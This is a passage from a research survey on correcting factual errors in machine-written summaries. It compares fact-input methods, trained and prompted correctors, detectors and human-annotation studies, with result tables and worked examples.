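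SpanFact's before-and-after figures should be compared with FASum's figures with and without its graph. In that comparison, SpanFact has a small advantage on CNN/DailyMail and none on XSum, according to the published figures. In FASum's early version, adding the graph slightly raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail. FTSum and ASGARD, two other systems that use extracted facts, also had higher ROUGE scores with those facts than without them. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that adding facts typically lowers scores by 5 to 10 points.

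Losses of that size do occur with heavy data filtering. Filtering by SummaC lowered PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score by 6.0 points in Chaudhury and colleagues' study. In Cao and Wang's XSum comparison, a model trained only on references without unsupported grammatical links scored 30.35 on ROUGE-L, compared with 37.14 for ordinary BART. Milder filters can avoid most of the loss, as Nan and colleagues' entity filter did on XSum.

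### Newer tests

SlotSum, the 2024 system that fills the slots of a template with known facts, combines both approaches. In the human evaluation in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, BART had a question-answering score of 1.458, and SlotSum scored 1.460 when the model predicted every slot value itself. With known facts in the slots, the score rose to 2.075, so the improvement came from the facts and not from the template. The system needs a reliable database entry for the subject, which most people and events in a news story don't have.

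Two recent studies of news summaries test only correctors. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) uses 819 news summaries from SummEdits, a collection whose makers altered names and relations in summaries and had people label the results. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) uses 100 SummEdits summaries, 57 of them wrong. It compares a new corrector with uncorrected summaries and with two versions of an older corrector, one that searches the web for evidence and one that receives the original article.

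A collection like SummEdits can't test a method that adds facts to the input, because the wrong summaries are already written and there is no summariser to give the facts to. More than half of the summaries in the 2026 sample are wrong, so a corrector has far more to repair there than in the output of a strong current model.

In a fair test, one language model would summarise the same articles with and without extracted facts, and a corrector would edit the summaries written without them. People would then label all three sets. The sample would have to be much larger than the 100 articles common in this research. If 6% of summaries were wrong and a method halved that rate, a study would need about 750 summaries per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

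## Human annotation of real errors and real corrections

Automatic scores often rank methods differently. FASum, for example, leads on FactCC but trails on several other scores. Human labels can settle some of these conflicts. They also show which kinds of errors occur in summaries, and therefore how many a method that replaces names could fix.

### Errors in news summaries

Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read 500 XSum articles, each with four machine-written summaries and the human-written reference. The annotators marked unsupported words as intrinsic or extrinsic errors. A summary counted as wrong only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label. Annotators then checked the unfaithful machine summaries against outside sources. The last column adds those they found to be true.

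| Summary | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TransS2S, not pretrained | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S, pretrained | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Human-written reference | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

The references contain unsupported material about as often as the machine summaries do, but they have fewer than half as many intrinsic errors. The researchers assumed the references were true without checking them.

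A second study, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), covers both main news collections and introduces FRANK, the set of labelled summaries later used to test FactEdit and pruning. Three crowd workers labelled every sentence of 2,250 summaries and chose a type for each error. They found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries.

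The researchers illustrate the error types with an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019. A summary makes an entity error if it names a COVID-19 vaccine instead, and a circumstance error if it dates the approval to 2014. A claim about vaccine trials in China, which the article doesn't mention, is an out-of-article error. A coreference error is a pronoun or similar word that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing.

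The last four columns break down the errors in the wrong summaries, which can have more than one type.

| Collection | Summariser | Wrong summaries | Entity | Circumstance | Out of article | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 6% | 6% | 17% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 46% | 0% | 4% | 39% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 23.8% | 25% | 8% | 17% | 33% |
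| XSum | TConvS2S | 89.8% | 24% | 18% | 45% | 1% |
| XSum | BertS2S | 83.7% | 25% | 23% | 38% | 0% |
| Both | All nine | 60.0% | 36% | 13% | 27% | 10% |

FRANK's entity errors include wrong ordinary nouns, while wrong dates and places usually count as circumstance errors and invented names as out-of-article errors. The 36% for entity errors therefore doesn't measure the share of wrong names and numbers. The three types add up to 76%, which is an upper limit for errors that involve an entity in one of these ways.

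The breakdown helps explain some of the correctors' results. Bottom-Up's drafts had many errors, and more than half were entity errors, so a corrector that replaces names had plenty to repair. BART made fewer errors on the same articles, and the most common type was coreference, which replacing a name usually can't fix. On XSum, the largest group was out-of-article errors, where the article may not contain the right name.

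The crowd workers agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was wrong, with a kappa of 0.58, but less well on the type of error (0.39). On a small sample, their majority verdict nearly always matched an expert's. The workers often missed pronouns that had nothing to refer to, probably because they had just read the article and knew who was meant.

### How well the older scores match these labels

A score can appear to agree with human ratings just because it separates weak summarisers from strong ones. Pagnoni and colleagues removed this effect with partial correlations. They essentially subtracted each summariser's average score from its scores and its average human rating from its ratings, then correlated what remained.

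| Score | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| QAGS, based on question answering | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA, based on question answering | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

FactCC's correlation with human judgements on XSum rises to 0.25 when computed on ranks instead of raw scores, but that is still weak. These figures undermine several earlier results. The main evidence that EnergySum made summaries more faithful was a rise in FEQA, which had no correlation with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, SpanFact nearly doubled a question-answering score while its FactCC score barely changed, and neither kind of score predicts human judgements well on that dataset.

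Maynez and colleagues also found that a question-answering score correlated very weakly with human labels of faithfulness (0.04), while an entailment classifier's score correlated much more strongly (0.43). When they used the classifier to choose one of four machine summaries for each article, human annotators judged 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system. This supports reranking, although the candidates came from four different summarisers and so varied more than the drafts in a single beam.

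### Separating true additions from false ones

One XSum article quotes a "Mr Juncker" speaking to the European Parliament. BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives neither his first name nor his office, but both are correct. Another summary placed a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe", but the siege took place at the Lindt Cafe.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, try to tell such cases apart without looking anything up. They blank out an entity e and ask two models how probable it is. One sees only c, the rest of the summary, and the other also sees the source S:

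prior = Π P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c)

posterior = Π P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, c, S)

The prior and the posterior are each the product of the probabilities of the entity's tokens. If the second model gives "Jean" a probability of 0.90 and "-Claude" 0.95, the posterior is 0.86. A source should give little support to a false entity, so "Waverley" might have a prior of 0.01 and a posterior of only 0.02.

Their classifier, EntFA, uses these two probabilities and whether the entity occurs in the source. It finds the 30 most similar entities in a labelled collection and takes a vote. If 27 of the 30 entities nearest to "Jean-Claude" are true, it labels the name true. If only 4 of those nearest to "Waverley" are true, it labels that name false. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

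The labelled collection has 2,838 entities from 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked the entities against the articles and, where necessary, the web.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
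| From the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

EntFA correctly judged whether an entity was true in 91.0% of test cases, but labelling every entity true would be right in about 85%. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for true and false entities, is more informative. EntFA scored 81.8, compared with about 46 for labelling everything true. EntFA also judged whether the article supports an entity, and was right in 92.9% of cases, the same as a simple check for the entity's words in the article.

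Most of the benefit came from the posterior, which is computed with access to the source. Removing it lowered macro-F1 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowered it only to 80.1. Accuracy was 78.5% on labels converted from the study by Maynez and colleagues, but the conversion was rough because the original annotators had judged whole summaries true or false.

EntFA measures plausibility, so a false name that fits the story well can pass as correct. The researchers also left out entities that come from the article but appear in the wrong role, so the results don't cover mistakes like "12 killed" in the Ruzhou draft.

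About half of the unsupported entities in this collection were true. Maynez and colleagues had reported that over 90% of extrinsic additions were wrong, and even for BertS2S only about one in ten summaries with such additions was true. The two findings are compatible because one counts entities and the other counts summaries. A summary with a correct first name and an invented place counts as one false summary, but as one true and one false entity. BART is also a stronger model than the systems in the older study.

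### Deleting or keeping true additions

Summarisers learn to add such details from XSum's references. Dong, Wieting and Verga linked the entities in articles and references to Wikidata and found that 59.9% of the places in the references were missing from the articles. They could reach 31.6% of these missing places by following a single Wikidata fact from an entity in the article, as with Wimblington and Cambridgeshire. Following up to three facts instead of one raised the share of all reference places they could find only from 59.8% to 60.3%.

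People were harder to find. Only 29% of those in the references also appeared in the article, and Wikidata supplied another 8%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Nan and colleagues, who found that 79.3% of the named entities in XSum's test references also appear in the articles. The matching method probably explains much of the gap. Dong, Wieting and Verga compared database entries, so a place counts as missing if the linking program overlooks it in the article or assigns it to a different entry.

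Most work on correction treats every entity that the source document doesn't support as an error. This rule lets anyone check a summary using only the document. It also protects against knowledge from the wrong time. Dong, Wieting and Verga point out that their copy of Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president, which was wrong for the period of the news articles.

Maynez and colleagues take the opposite view and accept additions that are true and improve the summary. They argue that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Cao, Dong and Cheung likewise think that readers benefit when a summary explains who Mr Juncker is.

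By their counts, removing every unsupported entity from the 800 BART summaries would eliminate 421 false or unconfirmed details and 441 true ones. Losing the true details may be acceptable in a hospital summary, where an invented test result could harm a patient. For a news summary, removing only the false details would be better if a system could identify them reliably, but EntFA's results suggest that this is only partly possible.

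Cao, Dong and Cheung also tried an intermediate approach during training, penalising the summariser only for reference entities that EntFA labelled false. The DAE score rose from 34.6 to 37.3, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 44.6. The share of entities that EntFA labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, but this measure is circular because EntFA also supplied the training signal.

The choice of standard affects how the two families compare. If a summary is scored only against its source, a corrector like CompEdit scores higher for deleting a true detail that the source doesn't mention, and a system that adds correct facts from a database scores lower.

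Newer collections distinguish unsupported statements that are true from those that are false. *FaithBench* labels an unsupported statement "benign" if world knowledge confirms it and uses "questionable" for unclear cases. Its annotators agreed poorly on both labels, so a standard that permits true additions is harder to test.

### Correctors compared with human corrections

Gao and colleagues tested correctors against corrections written by people. They took 500 conversations from each of two collections, SAMSum and DialogSum, and summaries of each conversation by four systems, 4,000 summaries in total. College students marked the errors and rewrote the wrong summaries with as few changes as possible, deleting words only when replacing them was difficult. About 40% of the SAMSum summaries and 44% of the DialogSum summaries needed correction.

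These pairs provide a simple test of automatic metrics, since the corrected summary should score higher. QuestEval scored the uncorrected summary higher in 47% of SAMSum pairs and the corrected one higher in 30%. After correction, the average FactCC score rose from 0.136 to 0.139 on SAMSum and fell from 0.286 to 0.276 on DialogSum.

The researchers therefore built FERRANTI, which compares individual edits. It aligns the draft with the human correction and lists the changes, such as replacing "reminds" with "teaches" or cutting "Derek and Phil" to "Derek". It does the same for the corrector's output and counts the edits that match. Precision (P) is the share of the corrector's edits that a person also made, and recall (R) is the share of the human edits that the corrector made. The final score gives more weight to precision, to discourage needless changes:

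F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose the human made 10 edits and the corrector made 5, of which 2 match the human's. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.2 and F₀.₅ is 0.33, or 33 out of 100. With precision and recall reversed, F₀.₅ would be 22.

Gao and colleagues trained correctors on artificial entity swaps, on 1,200 human-corrected summaries, or on the swaps and then the human corrections. For comparison, they trained other correctors to turn each draft into the dataset's reference summary.

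| Collection | Base model | Swaps | Human corrections | Swaps, then human corrections | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | BART | 4.2 | 5.6 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| SAMSum | PEGASUS | 9.5 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| SAMSum | T5 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 3.7 |
| DialogSum | BART | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| DialogSum | PEGASUS | 10.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| DialogSum | T5 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

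Adding human corrections to the swaps helped all three models on SAMSum, raising the average from 7.5 to 13.2. On DialogSum, only T5 improved, and only slightly. The average there fell from 7.5 to 4.7. Human corrections alone usually did worse than swaps alone, but there were about 30 times as many artificial examples as human ones.

All the scores are low, partly because each draft has only one human correction, so FERRANTI counts a different but valid repair as a mistake. The differences between training methods are therefore more meaningful than the scores themselves.

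Correctors trained on reference summaries did worst in most cases, yet they usually got the best automatic factuality scores. This confirms the researchers' concern about correctors that ignore the draft.

Balachandran and colleagues had found that errors generated by their language model were better than entity swaps for training a corrector, but on SAMSum the swaps usually did better. With T5, for example, correctors scored 8.9 after training on swaps and 1.6 after training on errors from the original FactEdit model. That model was trained on news, but retraining it on conversations made little difference. Chen and colleagues' candidate-swapping method scored at most 1.9 on either collection, and FactPegasus at most 3.0.

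On SAMSum, the trained correctors repaired some wrong names, verbs, pronouns and numbers. They scored zero on negation, words that link statements (such as "but" and "because"), and circumstances such as time and manner. After training on human corrections, they also failed to add missing words. Both collections consist of short everyday chats, so the results may not carry over to news. Another collection, DeFacto, offers human corrections for news.

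### Correctors and classifiers trained on the same errors

FactCC, the BART corrector and FC all learned from the same kinds of artificial swap. A corrector trained this way makes the kind of change that FactCC detects best, so its FactCC score can rise while other errors remain.

The classifier and the correctors also miss some of the same errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found that FactCC's scores had almost no correlation with human judgments on discourse errors, meaning wrong pronouns and wrong links between statements. In Gao and colleagues' tests, correctors trained on swaps never repaired a wrong link. If a corrector leaves or introduces a discourse error, FactCC is unlikely to detect it.

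This overlap has not consistently favoured post-editing. In the FactEdit study, a corrector trained on swaps lowered BART's FactCC score by 26 points, and in Cao and Wang's study, one lowered PEGASUS's by 11 points. FASum, a fact-input method, has scored higher on FactCC than post-editing in direct comparisons. Human judges also preferred summaries edited by SpanFact and FC to the original drafts, so at least part of the measured gain from these two methods is real.

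The age of the drafts is probably a bigger source of bias. On CNN/DailyMail, Pagnoni and colleagues found that FactCC, DAE and QAGS agreed with human judgments significantly better on summaries by models without pretraining. They conclude that artificial errors most closely resemble the mistakes of those older models. A corrector trained on swaps therefore has an easier task with Bottom-Up's drafts than with a modern summariser's, and a higher FactCC score on Bottom-Up's drafts is only weak evidence that the corrector would improve newer ones.

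Fact-input studies have similar problems. FASum's relation matching rate uses the same extractor that builds its graph, and summarisers trained with an entailment reward usually get high entailment scores. Independent human labels avoid these problems for both fact-input and output-editing methods.

### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved considerably since FactCC. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter detector that also explains its verdicts, and compares it with other detectors and general language models on 12 collections with human labels. The table gives macro-F1 for the two news collections. MiniCheck is a 7-billion-parameter detector trained on synthetic examples.

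| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| MiniCheck | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 |

GPT-5.2 is far better than GPT-4o on CNN/DailyMail but slightly worse on XSum. This may be partly because some summaries add true details that the article doesn't support, and a model may accept those details if they match facts it learned in training.

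AlignScore's result on CNN/DailyMail casts some doubt on the key-phrase and span-level training experiments, which used AlignScore on articles from that collection. But a badly placed cut-off between supported and unsupported would also lower its macro-F1, and would matter less for the experiments' average scores.

The human labels contain mistakes too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a check of 1,749 examples from collections like those used in such comparisons. Language models flagged suspicious cases, and five of the researchers inspected 344 of them. They found 117 wrong labels (7% of the 1,749) and 159 examples with no clear answer (9%). A perfect detector would therefore appear wrong on at least 7% of the original examples. Si and colleagues used the cleaned version.

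Detectors were right only about half the time on the deliberately hard articles in *FaithBench*. FaithJudge does better, but Tamber and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy falls to 72% when the judge is Qwen2.5-7B.

A detector that agrees with human annotators on finished summaries may still not measure the effect of an edit. Ramprasad (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, reports that some scores change more when a summary is harmlessly reworded than when a factual error is corrected. Adding empty sentences to a summary can also raise most of the scores. A ChatGPT-based judge was the most robust. This problem especially affects before-and-after tests of correctors, because most edits change only a few words.

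*Averaging Bias* gives error rates for single sentences. An annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

Such rates matter more as summaries improve. Suppose 6 of 100 sentences are wrong and a judge misjudges 10% of both the wrong and the right sentences. On average it flags 5.4 wrong sentences and 9.4 right ones, so most of the sentences it flags are correct. If a corrector then halves the errors to 3, the number of flagged sentences falls from 14.8 to 12.4, so the measured gain is 2.4 instead of 3. In general, a judge with an error rate of ε multiplies the true gain by 1 − 2ε. This holds only if the error rate is the same before and after editing. If the judge is more likely to accept the corrector's wording, its results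 can show a gain where there is none.

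## Experiments with language models prompted to edit summaries

Most earlier correctors had to be trained on artificial errors, but a general language model can edit a summary without that training. It receives the source, the draft and an instruction to make the draft agree with the source. It can change a verb, a cause or a whole clause as easily as a name, but it can also replace the draft with a different summary or add a new mistake.

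Many of these systems separate criticism from editing. *FactCorrector* (2026), which deals with errors in long answers, writes the general scheme with two models, a critic C and an editor R:

c = C(x, y)

y_new = R(x, y, c)

For a summary, x is the document and the request to summarise it, y is the draft, and c is the critic's feedback, which can be a yes or no, a score or a written comment.

### Editing with human feedback

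*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022), an early test with people as the critics, presented DeFacto, a collection of 2,561 summaries that PEGASUS wrote of XSum articles. Crowd workers found errors in 71% of them. For each wrong summary, a worker explained the error, picked a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for the repair and made the repair with as few changes as possible. For example, one article reported that the BBC denied faking a chase between an iguana and some snakes. The summary placed the scene in *Planet Earth II*, but the worker could not find that title in the article and wrote an instruction to remove it.

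The researchers fine-tuned T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, on these corrections and compared it with GPT-3.5, which they only prompted. The table covers drafts with known errors. QAFactEval is a question-answering score, and ROUGE-1 here measures overlap with the worker's correction.

| Editor | Feedback | QAFactEval | DAE | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.837 | 0.704 | 75.98 |
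| T0pp, fine-tuned | None | 2.248 | 0.835 | 77.04 |
| T0pp, fine-tuned | Human instruction | 2.470 | 0.904 | 88.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 2.351 | 0.892 | 36.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | Human instruction | 2.651 | 0.910 | 72.22 |
| Crowd worker | – | 2.550 | 0.905 | 100 |

Without an instruction, GPT-3.5 raised both consistency scores but changed the drafts far more than the workers did. Its versions had less in common with the workers' corrections than XSum's reference summaries did (40.30), which journalists had written without seeing any draft. GPT-3.5 seems to have written new summaries, as Gao and colleagues warned correctors might. In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write the repair instructions itself. For 23.9% of the wrong summaries, it answered that no editing was needed.

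These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a version of GPT-3.5 released in March 2023. The experiment with human instructions remains more relevant. Crowd workers judged 97% of a sample of 100 T0pp edits more consistent than the drafts. When a trained model wrote the instructions, workers found only 39% of them useful and another 31% partly useful. Hu and colleagues' comparison of human and automatic edits also suggests that finding an error is harder than repairing it.

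DeFacto's labels are incomplete, however. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people who rechecked the collection found numerous errors the workers had missed. Some explanations were also vague or merged several errors into one.

### A critic and an editor in a loop

Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, replaced the human critic with a language model. The same model serves as critic and editor, under different prompts:

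1. The critic reads two examples with scores, then the article and the draft, and rates the draft from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (faithful).
2. If the score is 5, the loop stops. With any lower score, the draft goes to the editor.
3. The editor names a wrong phrase, a type of error or both, and then rewrites the summary. The types are those of FRANK, such as entity error and out-of-article error.
4. The critic rates the new version, and the loop continues for up to five rounds.

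Each step runs in a separate session, so the critic's input does not include the editor's reasoning. When the researchers ran both roles in one session, the model edited far fewer drafts.

This example uses invented outputs for the Ruzhou draft, "12 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting". The critic gives the draft a 2. The editor identifies "12 killed" as the wrong phrase, labels it an entity error and returns "8 killed, 4 injured in central china school shooting". The word "shooting" remains because the prompt that asks for both phrase and type allows only one phrase per round. A good critic would now give a 4, because the source does not mention a shooting. In the next round the editor could write "8 high school students killed, 4 injured in central china", which a method that only swaps or deletes could not produce. But if the critic gave the first revision a 5, the loop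 would end with "shooting" still in the summary.

Lee and colleagues tested four language models on FRANK and compared them with CompEdit, the corrector that deletes unsupported entities. The table gives the results when the editor had to say which phrase was wrong.

| Editor | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC | ROUGE-1 | Wrong drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.434 | 0.795 | 0.374 | 0.364 | – |
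| CompEdit | 2.675 | 0.786 | 0.370 | 0.310 | 77.4% |
| text-bison-001 | 3.561 | 0.906 | 0.516 | 0.292 | 76.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.482 | 0.923 | 0.391 | 0.299 | 74.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.503 | 0.941 | 0.403 | 0.312 | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.642 | 0.803 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 98.6% |

All four models raised QAFactEval scores much more than CompEdit did, with a similar loss of ROUGE. With Llama, though, DAE and FactCC scores hardly changed. QAFactEval deserves more weight than the other two metrics because it agreed best with FRANK's human ratings. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.65 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.49 for FactCC and 0.39 for DAE. All three correlations were much lower on XSum.

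A higher QAFactEval score does not always mean fewer errors. On DeFacto, Llama's edits scored higher than the workers' own corrections on QAFactEval (2.667 against 2.550) but lower on DAE (0.856 against 0.905). Part of the QAFactEval gain may come from wording that makes the metric's questions easier to answer.

The last column, which the paper calls the "editing success rate", gives the share of wrong drafts that the editor changed, whether or not the new version was correct. Llama's 98.6% therefore means only that it rarely left a wrong draft unchanged.

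Human judgements better show how many drafts the loop repaired. Two judges checked 292 summaries that GPT-4 had edited. When the prompt asked for both the phrase and the error type, 203 summaries were consistent with the article and 89, or 30%, were not. The number of inconsistent summaries was 101 when the prompt asked for only the phrase and 132 when it asked for only the error type.

The judges did not rate the unedited drafts, but FRANK's earlier labels allow a rough comparison. Crowd workers had found errors in 43% of FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of its XSum summaries. After GPT-4's edits, the judges found errors in 31% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 30% of the XSum summaries. If the sample was typical of FRANK, the loop cut the share of wrong summaries by about two thirds on XSum and a little over a quarter on CNN/DailyMail. These reductions are larger than the older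 correctors achieved in hand counts, but FRANK's drafts come from weak summarisers, none of them large language models.

On a smaller set of 100 summaries, the average consistency rating rose from 3.47 to 3.73 after GPT-4's edits. The average coherence rating rose more, from 3.22 to 3.68, so some of the benefit came from better writing.

### Does the editor repair the error it names?

Asking the model to name the wrong phrase helped, but perhaps not because the model located errors accurately. Lee and colleagues found that the phrases Mixtral named in XSum summaries overlapped little with those that people had marked, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.31. When they gave Mixtral the human-marked phrases, QAFactEval rose only from 2.707 to 2.754, while DAE and FactCC fell slightly.

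The researchers conclude that reasoning about the error matters more than locating it exactly. Mixtral may also have rewritten so much of each one-sentence summary that the named phrase made little difference. In that case, some of the improvement came from writing a new sentence.

One of their successful cases fits this second reading. In the draft, the football club Leyton Orient was relegated after losing to Dagenham & Redbridge, but in fact Dagenham & Redbridge lost and were relegated. In the first edit, Dagenham & Redbridge won and kept their hopes of avoiding relegation alive. In the second, they lost but still had a chance of avoiding it. A later version correctly stated that they lost and were relegated. The final version, after four rounds, adds that they scored two goals and no longer names Leyton Orient.

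Most summaries passed the critic within four rounds, and the researchers report about a 50% improvement between the first and last rounds. Each extra round adds two calls to the model.

Newer models preserve the draft better than GPT-3.5. On DeFacto, Llama's edits had a ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.71 with the workers' corrections, compared with 0.37 for GPT-3.5 without instructions. Llama's score was close to the overlap between two workers' corrections of the same summary, which was about 0.72.

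### Checking each sentence before editing

A score for the whole summary does not tell the editor which sentence is wrong. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, therefore put a detector in front. Their method has three steps:

1. Detect: MiniCheck labels each sentence as supported or unsupported. If it finds no unsupported sentence, the draft stays as it is.
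2. Critique: for each unsupported sentence, a language model names the wrong phrase, explains the error and suggests a repair.
3. Refine: a language model edits the whole summary with all the critiques in view and an instruction to change as little as possible.

The editing method was tested on 267 short model-written summaries of broadcast interviews and on 272 longer summaries that Llama 2 wrote in response to requests from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rated each draft and its edited version from 1 to 5, and in most cases the two ratings were equal. The table covers the cases where they differed.

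| Critic and editor | Interviews: better | Interviews: worse | UltraChat: better | UltraChat: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 17% | 1% | 14% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 13% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 10% | 2% | 32% |

The fine-tuned versions learned from critiques and edits by GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the judge, so its ratings may be biased towards its own edits and those of models trained to imitate them.

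The detector limits which errors the critic can find, and it filtered out some that GPT-4 would have caught. People had written down the errors in the interview summaries, so the researchers could count how many the critic also described. With MiniCheck as the detector, GPT-4 described 61% of these errors and missed 38%, but when it checked every sentence itself, it described 76% and missed 18%.

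Small models depend much more on the detector. When prompted to judge every sentence, the fine-tuned Llama 3 labeled 99% of the wrong ones "no error". When the detector ran first, the model described 58% of the errors correctly.

When a critique was correct, the models usually made the edit successfully. In a manual check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the suggested changes and the fine-tuned Llama 3 carried out 96%. GPT-4 described 61% of the errors that people had found, so if it carried out 92% of the changes for those errors, it repaired about 56% of the total.

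ACUEval, another method from 2024, breaks a summary into atomic facts, which are claims too small to divide further, and marks the ones that fail a check. The Ruzhou draft might yield four: 12 people died, 4 were injured, the event took place in central China, and it was a school shooting. A fact-level detector could reject only the first and last claims, while a sentence-level detector can only reject the whole sentence. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that such yes-or-no labels can guide effective edits even without a written explanation.

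### New errors and needless edits

Prompted editors are often criticized for introducing errors, and one case from Lee and colleagues shows how a loop of critiques and edits can make this worse. The draft was about a Russian bill on passports, and human annotators had marked only the word "parliament" as wrong. In the first round, the editor changed a different part of the sentence and added a "brown threat" facing Russian speakers. It reworked that addition over the next two rounds, and the summary's QAFactEval score fell from 3.86 to 1.53. The loop stopped after the critic gave the summary a 5.

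Asking a model for an edit without any criticism is even riskier. In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used MiniCheck to measure the effect of several editing methods. The score here is higher when a summary's sentences have more support in the source. MediaSum contains broadcast interviews, and MeetingBank contains city council meetings.

| Method | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
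|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o edits directly | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet detects, GPT-4o edits | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o criticises and edits | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o detects, criticises and edits | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Several models or copies for each step | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Direct editing lowered the score by 5.2 points on MeetingBank, which had the best initial drafts. Adding a detector removed nearly all of that loss, and adding written critiques raised the score above that of the drafts. Seethakantha and colleagues found that a detector made a similar difference in revising hospital summaries.

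The MeetingBank results also show why relying on a single automatic judge is risky. GPT-4o rated its own direct edits 3.6 out of 5, the same as the drafts, although MiniCheck scores declined. MiniCheck is the more independent measure here because it was not used in making the edits. Wadhwa and colleagues, however, used it in their study to choose which sentences to edit.

As with the older correctors, whether an editor improves more drafts than it damages depends on how many drafts are wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues counted about 57% of their interview summaries as correct before editing. If all of GPT-4's improvements were to wrong drafts and all of its damage was to correct ones, it improved 49% of the wrong drafts and damaged 3.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would improve as many drafts as it damaged when about 7% of drafts were wrong. This estimate is pessimistic, since some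 of the damage probably fell on drafts that already had errors. It is close to the 6% for the BART corrector trained on entity swaps, although GPT-4 improved a far larger share of the wrong drafts.

The critic in a loop can send many correct drafts to the editor. Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 as a critic on FRANK. If it classified 75% of both the wrong and the correct drafts correctly, and 6% of drafts were wrong, it would send the editor 4.5 wrong drafts and 23.5 correct ones for every 100 it checked. An editor that repaired 70% of those wrong drafts would fix about 3, but it would cancel that gain if it introduced errors into 13% of the correct ones.

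The strongest editors in these experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and current models probably spoil fewer correct summaries.

### Deleting too much

An editor can also make a summary more faithful by deleting a whole sentence to remove one wrong detail. Yun and colleagues call this overcorrection. Measures such as MiniCheck and DAE do not penalise the omission.

ReFeed is meant to avoid this by giving the editor feedback on three qualities at once: faithfulness, completeness (whether the key facts are there) and conciseness. The feedback comes from an automatic evaluator and some of it is wrong, so the editor also has to decide which comments to follow. The researchers trained the editor, Llama 3.1 8B, on summary revisions from a larger model, QwQ-32B, along with the reasoning it wrote out while revising. They kept only examples in which the revision improved all three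 qualities and the output had the right format, which left 7,700 of about 29,000.

Yun and colleagues report that handling all the feedback together, with reasoning that can revise earlier choices, reduced the conflict between the three qualities. They also found the method robust to wrong feedback. The same kind of automatic evaluator helped select the training data, so human ratings of completeness would be stronger evidence.

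### Shared blind spots

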